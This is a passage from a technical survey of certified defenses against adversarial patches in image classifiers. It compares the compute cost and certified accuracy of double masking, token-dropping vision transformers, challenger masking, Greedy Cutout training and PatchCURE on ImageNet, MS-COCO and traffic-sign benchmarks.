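Adding masks increases the work of certification much faster than that of inference. Going from three masks per side to six multiplies the first round of inference by 4, from 9 passes to 36, and the certificate by nearly 15, from 45 images to 666. Masks the size of the patch would hide the least of the picture, but one would be needed for each of the 37,249 positions. A single certificate would then require classifying 694 million images, which would take ViT-B/16 about six weeks at the throughput of 191.7 images per second given earlier. With only four masks, a certificate needs just 10 images, but the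 classifier may have to recognize an object with 63% of the picture missing.

A larger patch does not require more passes if the masks grow with it. With 36 masks, the mask side rises from 64 pixels for a 32-pixel patch to 90 for a 64-pixel patch and 130 for a 112-pixel patch. Xiang and colleagues report that certified accuracy falls from 62.1% to 46.1% and then 20.5% across these three patch sizes. Clean accuracy was still above 80% for the largest patch.

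The covering property can easily fail at the edges of the image. The proof for Minority Reports assumes that each mask in a 3 by 3 block of positions fully hides the patch. The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group points out that this is false for a patch in a corner, which only one mask hides. The published guarantee therefore fails there, and the group fixes it by letting the masks start two pixels outside the image. PatchCleanser does not have this problem because it requires only one mask to hide each patch.

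### Several patch shapes and several patches

The proof works for any threat model with a covering mask set, including one with several patch shapes. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who may use any rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from 1 × 224 pixels to 22 × 22. Each of these thousands of shapes fits inside at least one of six larger rectangles: 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5. For example, a patch between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12 × 83 rectangle.

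Each of the six rectangles needs its own masks. With the published stride of 32 pixels, there are 168 in total, so the first round takes 168 passes. A certificate takes up to 14,196, which is 21 times as many as with the default 36 masks, and certifying 500 images took 11 to 12 hours. Certified accuracy was well below that for a 1% square, as reported earlier, but clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 85.4% compared with 84.2%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of masks, because a stray label on a clean image must now persist under more second masks.

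Several patches at once are far more expensive. To remove K patches, the defense may need K masks at the same time, so each combination of K masks takes the place of a single mask. Certification compares these combinations in pairs and must therefore check every combination of up to 2K masks. If C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j masks out of n, the number of distinct images is at most

C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, 2K)

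With 36 masks, the totals grow as follows.

| Patches (K) | First-round images | Distinct images to certify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 |

For their experiment with two patches, each covering 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues reduced the grid to 25 masks. The certificate then requires at most 15,275 distinct masked images, but the published script repeats mask combinations and runs 195,625 passes per image. The notes give a running time of about 100 hours for 500 images. Skipping the duplicates would make this nearly 13 times faster without affecting the guarantee.

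Certified accuracy on the 500 ImageNet images was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch covering 2% of the image. The total patch area is the same and the masks are almost exactly the same size, but the classifier must now be right with up to four squares hidden instead of two, or about 32% of the image instead of 16%.

Zhou and colleagues describe the same pattern for detection and recovery. Detecting one patch takes one mask and recovering from it takes two, and both numbers double for two patches. This also explains why MRCert needs up to four masks for the certificates it issues during deployment. If an attacker adds a patch to an input that already has one, the result can differ from the clean image by two patches.

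Double masking cannot issue such a certificate. Without a true label, the natural substitute is to check whether all the two-mask predictions match the prediction for the unmasked input. Zhou and colleagues proved that this check always fails if a patch has changed the unmasked prediction for a certified image, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label.

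## 2021 to 2022: dropping hidden tokens in vision transformers

PatchCleanser runs the network on each masked copy at full size, including the blank pixels. In 2021 and 2022, several groups avoided processing those pixels by using vision transformers, which can skip the hidden parts of an image. In voting defenses that give the network one narrow strip at a time, this removes about 85% of the operations in most passes. In double masking it removes only about 6%, because each mask hides little of the image.

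### How a transformer skips part of an image

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete rectangular grid. It can process a cropped strip as a smaller image, but a square hole in an image must be filled with blank pixels, and the filters do the same arithmetic on those pixels as on the rest.

A transformer can process a list of tokens of any length, because attention mixes whichever tokens are present. Each token includes an encoding of its position, so when some tokens are removed, the rest still encode their original positions in the image.

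Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, dropped hidden tokens in a defense known as Smoothed ViT. The defense blanks the hidden pixels, turns the whole image into tokens, deletes every token whose square is fully hidden, and runs the transformer's layers on the rest.

Deleting a token and keeping a blank one can produce different labels, because a blank token still has a position and receives some attention from the other tokens. Salman and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the two methods.

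### The cost of a layer

With N tokens of d numbers each, one layer of ViT-B needs about

12Nd² + 2N²d

multiplications. The first term covers the fully connected operations, which multiply each token by the layer's weights. The second covers attention, which compares every pair of tokens and then mixes them. Halving the number of tokens halves the first term and quarters the second.

For ViT-B, d is 768 and N is 197, including the class token. The first term is then 1,394 million and the second is 60 million, or 4% of the total. The two terms would be equal at 4,608 tokens. At the usual image size, the computation in a pass is therefore almost proportional to the number of tokens.

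A strip 19 pixels wide touches two columns of squares in most positions and three in the others. Each column has 14 squares, so 28 or 42 of the 196 image tokens remain. The formula gives the following operation counts for 12 layers, plus 0.1 billion for turning the image into tokens.

| Visible part of the image | Image tokens kept | Operations per pass (billions) | Share of a full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
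| Everything | 196 | 17.6 | 100% |
| 19-pixel strip touching two columns | 28 | 2.6 | 15% |
| 19-pixel strip touching three columns | 42 | 3.8 | 22% |
| Everything outside a 64-pixel mask | 180 to 187 | 16.1 to 16.7 | 92% to 95% |

### Smoothed ViT

Smoothed ViT uses the voting procedure of de-randomized smoothing, with 224 vertical strips for a 224-pixel image. Salman and colleagues trained the networks on strips 19 pixels wide and timed them on an A100, a data-center graphics card, in batches of 1,024 images. Without the defense, ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds per batch and ViT-B took 0.95 seconds. ViT-S, a smaller transformer, is similar in size to ResNet-50, and Wide ResNet-101-2 is somewhat larger than ViT-B.

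| Network | Strip width (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) | Seconds per 1,024 images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (2% patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 1 | 149.5 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S | 19 | 1 | 14.0 | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 1 | 694.5 | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B | 19 | 1 | 31.5 | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViT-B | 37 | 1 | 58.7 | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B | 19 | 10 | 3.2 | 68.3% | 36.9% |
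| ViT-B | 37 | 10 | 5.9 | 72.6% | 36.1% |

Running ViT-B on 224 full-size images would take 224 × 0.95 = 213 seconds per batch. With 19-pixel strips it took 31.5 seconds, or 15% of that, which agrees with the operation count.

Smoothed ViTs were 6 to 22 times as fast as smoothed ResNets of similar size. This comparison slightly overstates the transformers' advantage, because the ResNets processed all the blank pixels. Cropping the strips, as the PatchGuard paper had suggested, would have made the ResNets faster too.

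The transformers were also much better at recognizing objects from a strip. In the table, ViT-S's certified accuracy was 13 points higher than ResNet-50's. Part of this gap arose because the training strips were a poor width for ResNet-50. Training it on 37-pixel strips raised its certified accuracy to 27%, still 6 points below ViT-S's.

Using wider strips at test time raised ViT-B's clean accuracy by 4 points without retraining and left certified accuracy almost unchanged. A wider strip shows more of the object, but a patch can then touch more of the strips. Wider strips also keep more tokens, so the running time nearly doubled.

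### Using fewer strips

The last two rows of the table combine token dropping with a wider spacing between strips. A spacing of 10 pixels reduces the number of strips from 224 to 23. The overlap formula given earlier shows that a patch p pixels wide touches at most ⌈(p + b − 1)/s⌉ strips of width b at spacing s, and this bound determines the lead that the true label needs. (The appendix of the Smoothed ViT paper prints s in place of b, but the reported accuracies fit the version given here.) With 19-pixel strips and a spacing of 10, the bound is 5 for both 23-pixel and 32-pixel patches, which explains why Salman and colleagues report the same certified accuracy, 36.9%, for patches covering 1% and 2% of the image.

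This bound assumes that the strips are evenly spaced, but the spacing is uneven at the edge of the image. Because the strips wrap around and 224 is not a multiple of 10, the strips that start at pixels 220 and 0 are only 4 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch at the left edge touches six strips, which start at pixels 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30.

The 36.9% is therefore probably too high. With a bound of six, certified accuracy would be 31.4%. Salman and colleagues report this figure for a 39-pixel patch, for which the formula gives six. Checking each patch position separately might recover some of the difference. A spacing that divides 224, such as 8 or 14, would avoid the problem. The problem does not affect the results with all 224 strips.

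Salman and colleagues also tested showing the network squares instead of strips. Covering every position would take 50,176 passes, so they spaced the squares out as well. Certified accuracy was up to 5 points lower than with strips.

### What ECViT and ViP changed

*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced ECViT, which changes both the training and the way strips pass through the network. The training gets harder in three stages. The network first receives about 60% of an image and learns to reconstruct the tokens of the whole image, then receives 30% and reconstructs 60%, and finally receives one strip and reconstructs the 30% around it. It also learns to classify the image at the same time.

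At inference, ECViT processes neighbouring strips in one pass but restricts attention so that each token attends only to tokens in its own strip. With 37-pixel strips, each pass handles about six, which reduces the number of passes from 224 to about 37. The number of operations hardly changes because the network still processes the tokens of every strip, but fuller passes make better use of the graphics card.

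ECViT reached 78.6% clean and 41.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet. A batch of 1,024 images took 40.5 seconds, compared with 136.8 seconds for ViT-B without token dropping. Chen and colleagues report a 10-point gain in certified accuracy over this plain ViT-B, which scored 31.9%. However, Salman and colleagues had already obtained 38.2% with the same network and strip width, so the improvement over Smoothed ViT is closer to 3.5 points. Most of that improvement probably comes from the staged training, because certified accuracy was 38.8% with only the first stage of training.

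Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP*, kept Smoothed ViT's recovery procedure and changed the starting point for training. Their network had first learned to fill in hidden squares of images, a method called masked autoencoding. This is good preparation for classifying incomplete images and adds nothing to the cost of inference. With 37-pixel strips, clean accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.8% and certified accuracy from 38.2% to 40.4%. A larger transformer reached 45.4% certified accuracy with 19-pixel strips at a spacing of 5, but each pass through it costs more. (Li and colleagues also used spacings of 5 and 10, neither of which divides 224, so their strided results may have the same edge problem.)

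### Why fewer operations may not save time

The PatchCURE paper lists 920.8 billion operations per image for Smoothed ViT with 37-pixel strips, and 920.9 billion for de-randomized smoothing with ResNet-50. The near match is a coincidence, not a copying error. ResNet-50 takes 4.11 billion operations per pass, or 921 billion for 224 passes. A 37-pixel strip touches three columns of squares in 168 of its positions and four in the other 56. By the formula above, a ViT-B pass takes 3.8 billion operations with three columns and 5.0 billion with four, so the average over all 224 positions is also 4.11 billion.

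The same paper's count of 3,938.4 billion for ViP is misleading because it equals the count for 224 passes with every token kept, whereas Li and colleagues drop fully hidden tokens. With the same network and strips as Smoothed ViT, ViP should also need about 921 billion.

When Xiang and colleagues ran Smoothed ViT on one image at a time, it took 1,577 milliseconds per image, or 7.0 milliseconds per strip. A full pass of ViT-B took 7.5 milliseconds, so dropping tokens saved almost no time per pass even though it removed more than three quarters of the operations.

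This is probably because a few dozen tokens leave most of the graphics card idle, while the overhead of running 12 layers in sequence stays the same. Smoothed ViT used no more memory than an undefended ViT-B, which suggests that this implementation processed the strips one by one. Salman and colleagues had measured the full saving with large batches. A deployed system that receives single images would have to process many strips together to benefit.

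### Skipping tokens to detect a patch

*PatchCensor* applies the idea to a defense that, like Minority Reports, hides a small region and shows the network the rest. It hides tokens with an attention mask, which specifies the tokens that attention may use. The network processes the remaining tokens exactly as if the hidden ones were absent, because attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Saving computation requires removing the hidden tokens from the list, which the mask alone doesn't do.

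The token grid also reduces the number of positions to check. A patch p pixels wide overlaps at most ⌈(p − 1)/16⌉ + 1 tokens along each axis, which is three for a 32-pixel patch. A window of 3 by 3 tokens has 12 × 12 = 144 positions, so 144 passes can cover all 37,249 positions of the patch. The defense accepts the label if all the predictions agree and raises an alert otherwise.

PatchCensor used an existing ViT without retraining it and certified 67.1% of ImageNet images for detection against a 2% patch. ViP, again using a network pretrained by masked autoencoding, raised this to 74.6%. The two papers give clean accuracies of 81.8% and 83.7%, but these are for the undefended networks. If an alert on a clean image counts as an error, clean accuracy equals certified accuracy, because both require every prediction to be correct. The PatchCURE paper therefore lists both as 74.6% for ViP.

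Li and colleagues also tried hiding full-height bands instead of square windows. For a 32-pixel patch, a band must be three token columns wide and has only 12 possible positions. It hides 42 tokens, compared with 9 for a window. By the formula, making fewer passes reduces the work 12-fold and dropping more tokens reduces it by a further factor of about 1.2, for a total reduction of about 15-fold.

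Certified accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.6%. For smaller patches that touch at most 2 by 2 tokens, the time per image fell from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds and certified accuracy from 77.7% to 74.5%.

### Partly hidden tokens and the certificate

A mask that does not line up with the 16-pixel grid hides some squares only partly. Smoothed ViT keeps the tokens of these squares but blanks their hidden pixels first. PatchCensor and ViP's detection method instead remove every token that the patch could touch, which makes the hidden region slightly larger. Both approaches are safe, but keeping a partly hidden token with all its original pixels would not be, since it could bring part of the patch into the network.

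Certification and inference must also use the same rule for dropping tokens, because double masking's proof applies to one particular classifier and changing the rule changes the classifier. Suppose certification keeps blank tokens while the deployed system drops them. For some pair of masks, the classifier used for certification may predict the true label while the deployed one predicts a wrong label. The image would then have a certificate even though the deployed system lacks two-mask correctness, and an attacker might be able to exploit that pair.

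The small average difference that Salman and colleagues measured does not rule this out, because a certificate needs all 666 predictions to be correct. The safe procedure is to certify the exact network that will be deployed, with tokens dropped in the same way.

The choice of tokens must not depend on hidden pixels either. For example, a system might save more computation by running the unmasked image through a few layers and keeping only the tokens that seem important. The patch could then influence which tokens are kept, so even under a mask that covers the patch completely, the network might receive different tokens for the attacked image than for the clean one, and the proof would no longer apply.

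### Why double masking gains so little

Double masking is the more valuable target because its certified accuracy is about 20 points higher than ECViT's. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) likewise reports that masking-based recovery has overtaken voting.

Voting on strips takes much less computation than the first round of double masking only if the strips are spaced out. That round's 36 full passes of ViT-B take 632 billion operations per image. With all 224 strips and hidden tokens dropped, Smoothed ViT needs about 615 billion at a strip width of 19 pixels and 921 billion at 37. At a spacing of 10 pixels, 19-pixel strips need only 63 billion, less than four full passes.

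Double masking uses masks 64 pixels wide that start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis. Along either axis, a mask at the first or last position fully hides four squares, and a mask at any of the other positions hides three. A mask therefore hides 16 tokens in a corner of the image, 12 along an edge and 9 elsewhere, for an average of 11.1 tokens, or 5.7% of the image. Dropping these tokens reduces the first round from 632 to 595 billion operations, the equivalent of 34 full passes instead of 36.

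Aligning the masks with the token grid would help slightly. If they start at pixels 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160 along each axis, every mask hides exactly 16 whole tokens. The set still covers every 32-pixel patch, because each mask covers patches at 33 starting positions along an axis and the masks are only 32 pixels apart. The first round would take as much compute as 33 full passes. Certification would save up to 17% of the compute per image when both masks are applied, since two masks that do not overlap hide 32 tokens.

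## 2022 to 2026: getting by with fewer masked images

Dropping hidden tokens barely speeds up double masking, because every masked copy still shows most of the image. A larger saving has to come from classifying fewer copies. The simplest way is to use fewer, larger masks, which cuts the first round from 36 forward passes to 9 or 4 but lowers certified accuracy. Challenger masking limits the second round to 35 passes, which helps only when the first-round predictions differ. Better training doesn't remove any passes by itself, but it can recover much of the accuracy lost by using fewer masks.

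### Four masks instead of 36

Xiang and colleagues varied the number of masks for ViT-B/16 on 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, against a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Masks | Mask side (pixels) | Milliseconds per image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 672.4 | 83.8% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 128 | 78.8 | 82.7% | 44.3% |

The time fell by a factor of 8.5, close to the ninefold cut in the number of masks. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points and certified accuracy by 17.9.

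With four masks, the certificate requires correct predictions on 10 images instead of 666, but most of the 10 are very hard. The masks start at pixels 0 and 96 along each axis, so two adjacent masks blank out a band 128 pixels wide across the whole image and leave a strip of 96 pixels. The classifier has to recognize the object from each of the top, bottom, left and right strips alone. The two diagonal pairs leave only two 96-pixel squares in opposite corners. Each of the four masks also covers the 32 by 32 square at the center, so that square is hidden in all 10 images.

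Clean accuracy drops less because it depends mostly on single masks, which hide 33% of the image rather than up to 63%, and because the second round can still reject a stray label.

Nine masks are a reasonable compromise. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained their own ViT-B/16 with PatchCleanser's method and tested it with 9 and 36 masks. Going from 36 masks to 9 lowered certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 61.2% to 55.2%, and clean accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5%. Going from 9 to 4 lowers certified accuracy by roughly 11 more points, if the two groups' networks are comparable.

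The returns diminish because a mask can never be narrower than the patch. Going from 4 masks to 9 narrows each mask from 128 pixels to 96 and adds 5 passes to the first round. Narrowing them by another 32 pixels, to 64, takes 27 more passes. Using 144 masks would add 108 more and narrow the masks by only 16 pixels. Xiang and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy rose steeply, then levelled off.

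Smoothed ViT, which votes on strips of the image, takes nearly as much computation with 23 strips as four full passes. Its clean accuracy is about 14 points lower than that of a defense with four masks, and its certified accuracy is at least 7 points lower.

The defense takes 78.8 milliseconds per image on the RTX 2080 Ti used for the test. That is about 13 images per second, still too slow for ordinary video. Xiang and colleagues suggest running it on only some of the frames, though the guarantee would then cover only those frames.

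Newer results on a different task suggest that moderate cuts in the number of masks reduce accuracy only slightly. *PatchDEMUX* applies double masking to MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which a classifier has to find all the objects present, out of 80 classes. Accuracy is measured by average precision, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the classifier finds. Going from 36 masks to 16 lowered average precision by at most 2 points, both on clean images and in the certified lower bound. With 4 masks, it dropped from 83.8 to 78.7 on clean images.

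The time savings were larger than for single labels. The median time per image was 5,669 milliseconds with 36 masks, 1,892 with 16 and 317 with 4, so using one-ninth as many masks made the defense about 18 times as fast. A second round begins whenever the masks disagree about any of the 80 classes, which happens often, and the time it takes grows faster than the number of masks.

### Challenger masking

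In an appendix, Xiang and colleagues describe a second round that uses the same masks but requires less computation. Here, a mask's label means the classifier's prediction when only that mask is on the image.

1. Run the classifier under each of the n masks. If all the labels agree, return the shared label.
2. Otherwise, pick one mask at random as the candidate.
3. Pick at random another remaining mask with a different label as the challenger. Put both masks on the image and run the classifier once. If the prediction matches the challenger's label, discard the candidate and make the challenger the new candidate. In all other cases, discard the challenger.
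4. Repeat step 3 until all the remaining masks have the same label, and return that label.

This algorithm returns the true label y on every patched version of an image with two-mask correctness. Some mask m\* hides the whole patch, so its label is y and it is only compared with masks that have a different label. In each of these contests, m\* hides the patch, so the classifier predicts y. If m\* is the challenger, the prediction matches its label and the candidate is eliminated. If m\* is the candidate, the prediction does not match the challenger's label and the challenger is eliminated. So m\* is never eliminated. The contests end only when all the remaining masks share a label, which must be y because m\* is one of them.

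Each contest takes one forward pass and discards one mask. At least one mask has to remain, so there are at most n − 1 contests, and the whole procedure takes at most

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

passes. For n = 36 this is 71, compared with 666 for double masking when it stores and reuses its results. At 16.7 milliseconds per pass, the time of the undefended ViT-B/16 in the same experiments, the worst case drops from about 11 seconds to 1.2. That matters if an attacker tries to stall the system by provoking many different labels.

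The gain is smaller in other situations. In the usual case, where the image is clean and the prediction is the same under every mask, both algorithms take 36 passes.

Inference is barely faster on a typical successful attack either, where the model predicts the true label under only one mask. That mask has to be combined with each of the 35 others, so the total is 71 passes instead of 72.

The saving on clean images comes from cases where a single mask changes the label and adding a second mask restores it. One contest then decides the label after 37 passes, while double masking may run up to 72. However, the contests must run one after another because each result determines the next pair. Double masking can process a whole second round as a batch, which uses a graphics card more efficiently.

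### Why challenger masking loses clean accuracy

In the ImageNet comparison by Xiang and colleagues, challenger masking was faster on clean images but less accurate than double masking, so they kept double masking as the main algorithm.

Double masking accepts a minority label only if one mask keeps that label under every possible second mask. Challenger masking has no such requirement, so several masks that give the same wrong label can together eliminate every mask that gives the correct one, even if none could alone.

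A small example shows how this can happen. A clean image has the true label y. Masks 1 and 2 give the wrong label b, and masks 3, 4 and 5 give y. The relevant pairs of masks give these predictions:

| Pair of masks | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | b |
| 1 and 4 | y |
| 2 and 3 | y |
| 2 and 4 | b |
| 2 and 5 | b |

Suppose mask 3 is the first candidate and is compared with mask 1. The prediction for the pair is b, so mask 1 eliminates mask 3. Mask 4 then eliminates mask 1, mask 2 eliminates mask 4, and mask 5 does not eliminate mask 2. Only mask 2 remains, so the algorithm returns b. Double masking would reject mask 1 because of its pair with mask 4, and mask 2 because of its pair with mask 3. It would then return the majority label, y, which is correct.

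The result also depends on the random order, so the same photograph can get different labels on different runs. For example, if mask 4 starts as the candidate and meets masks 1 and 2, and mask 3 then challenges mask 2, only masks 3 and 5 remain and the algorithm returns y. An image with two-mask correctness, however, always gets the right label.

### The certificate still needs every pair

Challenger masking tests at most 35 pairs of masks when it classifies an image, but measuring its certified accuracy still takes up to 666 passes per image. Certification has to cover every patch position and every order of contests, so any pair of masks could affect the result.

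Here too, a single pair of masks that gives the wrong label on the clean image is enough for an attack. Suppose the classifier predicts the wrong label b under masks 1 and 2 together. The attacker then needs the same patch as against double masking, one that only mask 1 hides and that makes the classifier predict b under each of the other 35 masks. The defense keeps mask 1's label only if mask 1 passes a check against every other mask, and it fails the check against mask 2.

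Challenger masking and double masking have the same certified accuracy because both depend on two-mask correctness. Using fewer masks reduces the passes needed for both certification and inference. With nine masks, certifying an image takes at most 45 passes, and challenger masking takes at most 17. *CertMask* tries to avoid mask pairs altogether.

### Training on the worst masks

An image loses its certificate if the network misclassifies it under even one pair of masks, so the network has to do well on the hardest pairs. Saha and colleagues noticed that networks trained with random Cutout, PatchCleanser's default, still failed on some images in which the masks left recognizable parts of the object visible.

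Their method, Greedy Cutout, searches for a pair of masks that produces a high loss and trains the network on the image with both masks applied. It first tries each mask alone and keeps the one with the highest loss, which is the one that leaves the true label with the lowest predicted probability. It then adds each of the other masks in turn and again keeps the one with the highest loss. With n masks, this takes 2n − 1 forward passes per training image, or 17 for 9 masks and 71 for 36. Trying every pair would take 45 passes for 9 masks and 666 for 36.

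A greedy search can miss the worst pair. Two masks that each hide half of an animal's head may do little damage separately and a lot together. In practice this hardly mattered. Saha and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the training masks for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with certification against a 3% patch:

| Choice of training masks | Search passes per training image | Certified accuracy, 9 masks | Certified accuracy, 36 masks |
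|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs from the defense's own masks | 0 | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| Masks over the region most important to the prediction | 4 | 46.9% | 51.1% |
| Greedy search, 9 masks | 17 | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Greedy search, both sizes | 26 | 51.2% | 56.6% |
| Greedy search, 36 masks | 71 | 50.0% | 57.6% |
| Every pair, 9 masks | 45 | 51.6% | 54.9% |

With nine masks, the greedy search did as well as trying every pair. Hiding the region that seemed most important to the network was much less effective. Saha and colleagues suspect that the long straight edges of the masks also mislead the network, so that the most important region is not always the worst place for a mask.

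The recommended version searches over both mask sizes. For a 3% patch, each of the nine 100-pixel masks is exactly the union of four of the 36 smaller, 69-pixel masks. Each round therefore tries the nine large masks and then only the four small masks that make up the worst of them, which takes 13 passes per round and 26 over the two rounds. The method trains on two masked images, one with two large masks and one with two small ones.

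This shortcut works only when the small masks fit together into the large ones. They don't for a 2% patch on a 224-pixel image, where the strides are 65 and 33 pixels. *PatchDEMUX* left out the two-size search because of similar difficulties.

The search adds a lot of computation to training. Saha and colleagues trained for 10 epochs, going through ImageNet's 1.3 million training images 10 times. At 26 passes per image, the search adds about 340 million forward passes, ten times as many as certifying the whole validation set with 36 masks. These passes are needed only once, however. If the training allows a system to use 9 masks instead of 36, it saves 27 passes on each image and makes up for the search after about 13 million images, which a camera recording 30 frames per second produces in five days.

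### Can training make nine masks enough?

The table compares the two-size version of Greedy Cutout with PatchCleanser's random Cutout, using Saha and colleagues' ImageNet results. The clean accuracy figures are for masks designed for a 2% patch.

| Network | Training | Masks | Clean accuracy | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Random | 36 | 83.2% | 61.2% | 58.1% |
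| ViT-B/16 | Random | 9 | 82.5% | 55.2% | 52.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Greedy | 9 | 81.2% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Greedy | 36 | 82.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 36 | 81.2% | 54.3% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 9 | 80.9% | 48.7% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Greedy | 9 | 80.3% | 52.8% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Greedy | 36 | 80.9% | 58.9% | 56.6% |

For a 3% patch, nine masks with Greedy Cutout give about the same certified accuracy as 36 masks with random Cutout, using a quarter of the first-round passes. ViT-B/16 reaches 57.7% against 58.1%, and ResNet-50 reaches 51.2% against 50.9%. For a 2% patch, Greedy Cutout recovers only part of the accuracy lost by using fewer masks, 3.5 of the 6 points for ViT-B/16. It may have helped most with the 3% patch because the training masks were the right size for that patch.

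Clean accuracy is lower with nine masks and greedy training than with 36 masks and random training, by 2 points for ViT-B/16 and about 1 point for ResNet-50. A system that can run 36 passes still does better with them, because greedy training also raises certified accuracy with the larger mask set.

The clean loss may be specific to ImageNet. On MS-COCO with 36 masks, *PatchDEMUX* reports a clean average precision of 85.3 with Greedy Cutout, 85.0 with random Cutout and 83.8 with neither. Greedy Cutout also raised the certified lower bound almost a point above random Cutout's. Searching with 9 masks during training gave nearly the same clean result as searching with 36.

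### Traffic signs

Traffic signs are a harder case because a single mask can hide the symbol that gives a sign its meaning. Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. They trained networks on images with pairs of masks drawn at random from the defense's own set of 36. For half of the images, they drew one of the two masks from the 16 nearest the center. The method added no forward passes to training because it masked every training image and did not search for the worst pair.

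| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with defense | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, no defense | Accuracy under attack, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small convolutional network | Masked | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Masked | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

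With normal training, the defense lowered accuracy against these patches by 2 to 3 points because the networks misread the masked signs. After masked training, it raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points. The figures come from a sample of 2,000 test images, and Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once. Gains of more than 50 points are far too large to be sampling error.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from this particular training method. Saxena and colleagues call their baseline the original PatchCleanser, but they trained its networks without masking, whereas PatchCleanser's default training includes random Cutout. Xiang and colleagues had already found that random Cutout raised ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. On ImageNet, Saha and colleagues found that training with random pairs of the defense's own masks was no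 better than training with random Cutout. Ordinary Cutout might therefore have produced most of the improvement on signs. The preference for central masks could still matter, but Saxena and colleagues did not test it separately.

Masked training leaves n at 36, but it can reduce the average number of passes at inference. In the normally trained small network, the error rates for central and border masks differed so much that the masks must have disagreed on at least 56% of clean signs, and each disagreement forces a second round. After masked training, at least the 53.5% of signs with a certificate need only the first 36 passes.

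Nine masks would probably be too few for traffic signs. On a 128-pixel image with a 20-pixel patch, going from 36 masks to nine would widen each mask from 38 pixels to 56, and the central mask would hide most of the digits on many speed-limit signs. Saxena and colleagues tested only the 36-mask set.

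## 2023 to 2024: PatchCURE computes local features once and masks them afterwards

Even with only four masks, double masking sends every masked copy through the whole network. PatchCURE, which Xiang and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, runs the early layers only once, on the unmasked image. It then masks the features at a chosen split layer and runs the remaining layers once per mask. If nine of ViT-B/16's 12 layers run only once, a first round with six masks takes the equivalent of 2.25 forward passes instead of 6. Masking features is safe only if the early layers have small receptive fields, so PatchCURE has to change the network and retrain it.

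In an ordinary vision transformer, the patch would affect every token by the split layer, as Xiang and colleagues illustrate in their talk slides. With small receptive fields, it can affect only a limited block of features, and one mask can hide the whole block.

### Splitting the network

PatchCURE starts from an ordinary classifier with L layers and changes it as follows:

1. Choose a split layer k between 0 and L. The first k layers form the early part of the network, and the remaining L − k layers form the later part.
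2. Convert the early part so that each of its features depends on only a small region of the image.
3. Keep the design of the later part, and insert double masking between the two parts.

ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so the label "k9" in the paper means that nine layers run once and three run for every mask.

To classify an image, the defense runs the early part only once to get a feature map, which is a grid of feature vectors. For each mask, it sets the covered vectors to zero and runs the later part on the masked map. If the labels differ, it starts a second round, as in PatchCleanser, and applies two masks at a time to the same stored feature map.

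Xiang and colleagues also tried replacing double masking between the two parts with a single round of masking that raises an alert when the labels disagree, as in Minority Reports. This version detects attacks instead of recovering the correct label.

### Local attention

For vision transformers, PatchCURE divides the 14 by 14 grid of tokens into fixed groups and lets each token attend only to tokens in its own group. The paper tests three groupings:

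- 14x2 groups are two token columns wide and as high as the image, so each covers a strip of 224 by 32 pixels.
- 14x1 groups are single columns and cover 224 by 16 pixels.
- 2x2 groups are squares that cover 32 by 32 pixels.

No information passes between groups, so a token's receptive field is exactly the region of its group, however many local layers the network has. The groups must be the same in all of these early layers, because if they shifted between layers, a patch could affect groups it doesn't overlap.

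The 196 image tokens form 19,110 pairs under global attention, but only 2,646 under local attention with 14x2 groups. This hardly reduces the total computation, since attention accounts for only about 4% of ViT-B's operations at this image size.

A single class token that attended to all the groups would pick up the patch's influence and spread it to the other groups in the next layer. Xiang and colleagues mention adding and removing class tokens as part of the overhead of local attention. Their operation counts suggest one class token per group, which makes 203 tokens for 14x2, 210 for 14x1 and 245 for 2x2, compared with 197 in the ordinary network. With these totals, the formula for a layer's operation count gives 17.5, 18.0 and 20.9 billion operations for 12 local layers, close to the paper's 17.6, 18.1 and 21.1 billion. At the split, the defense has to remove each group's class token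 or mask it together with its group, because the token could otherwise carry the patch's influence past the mask.

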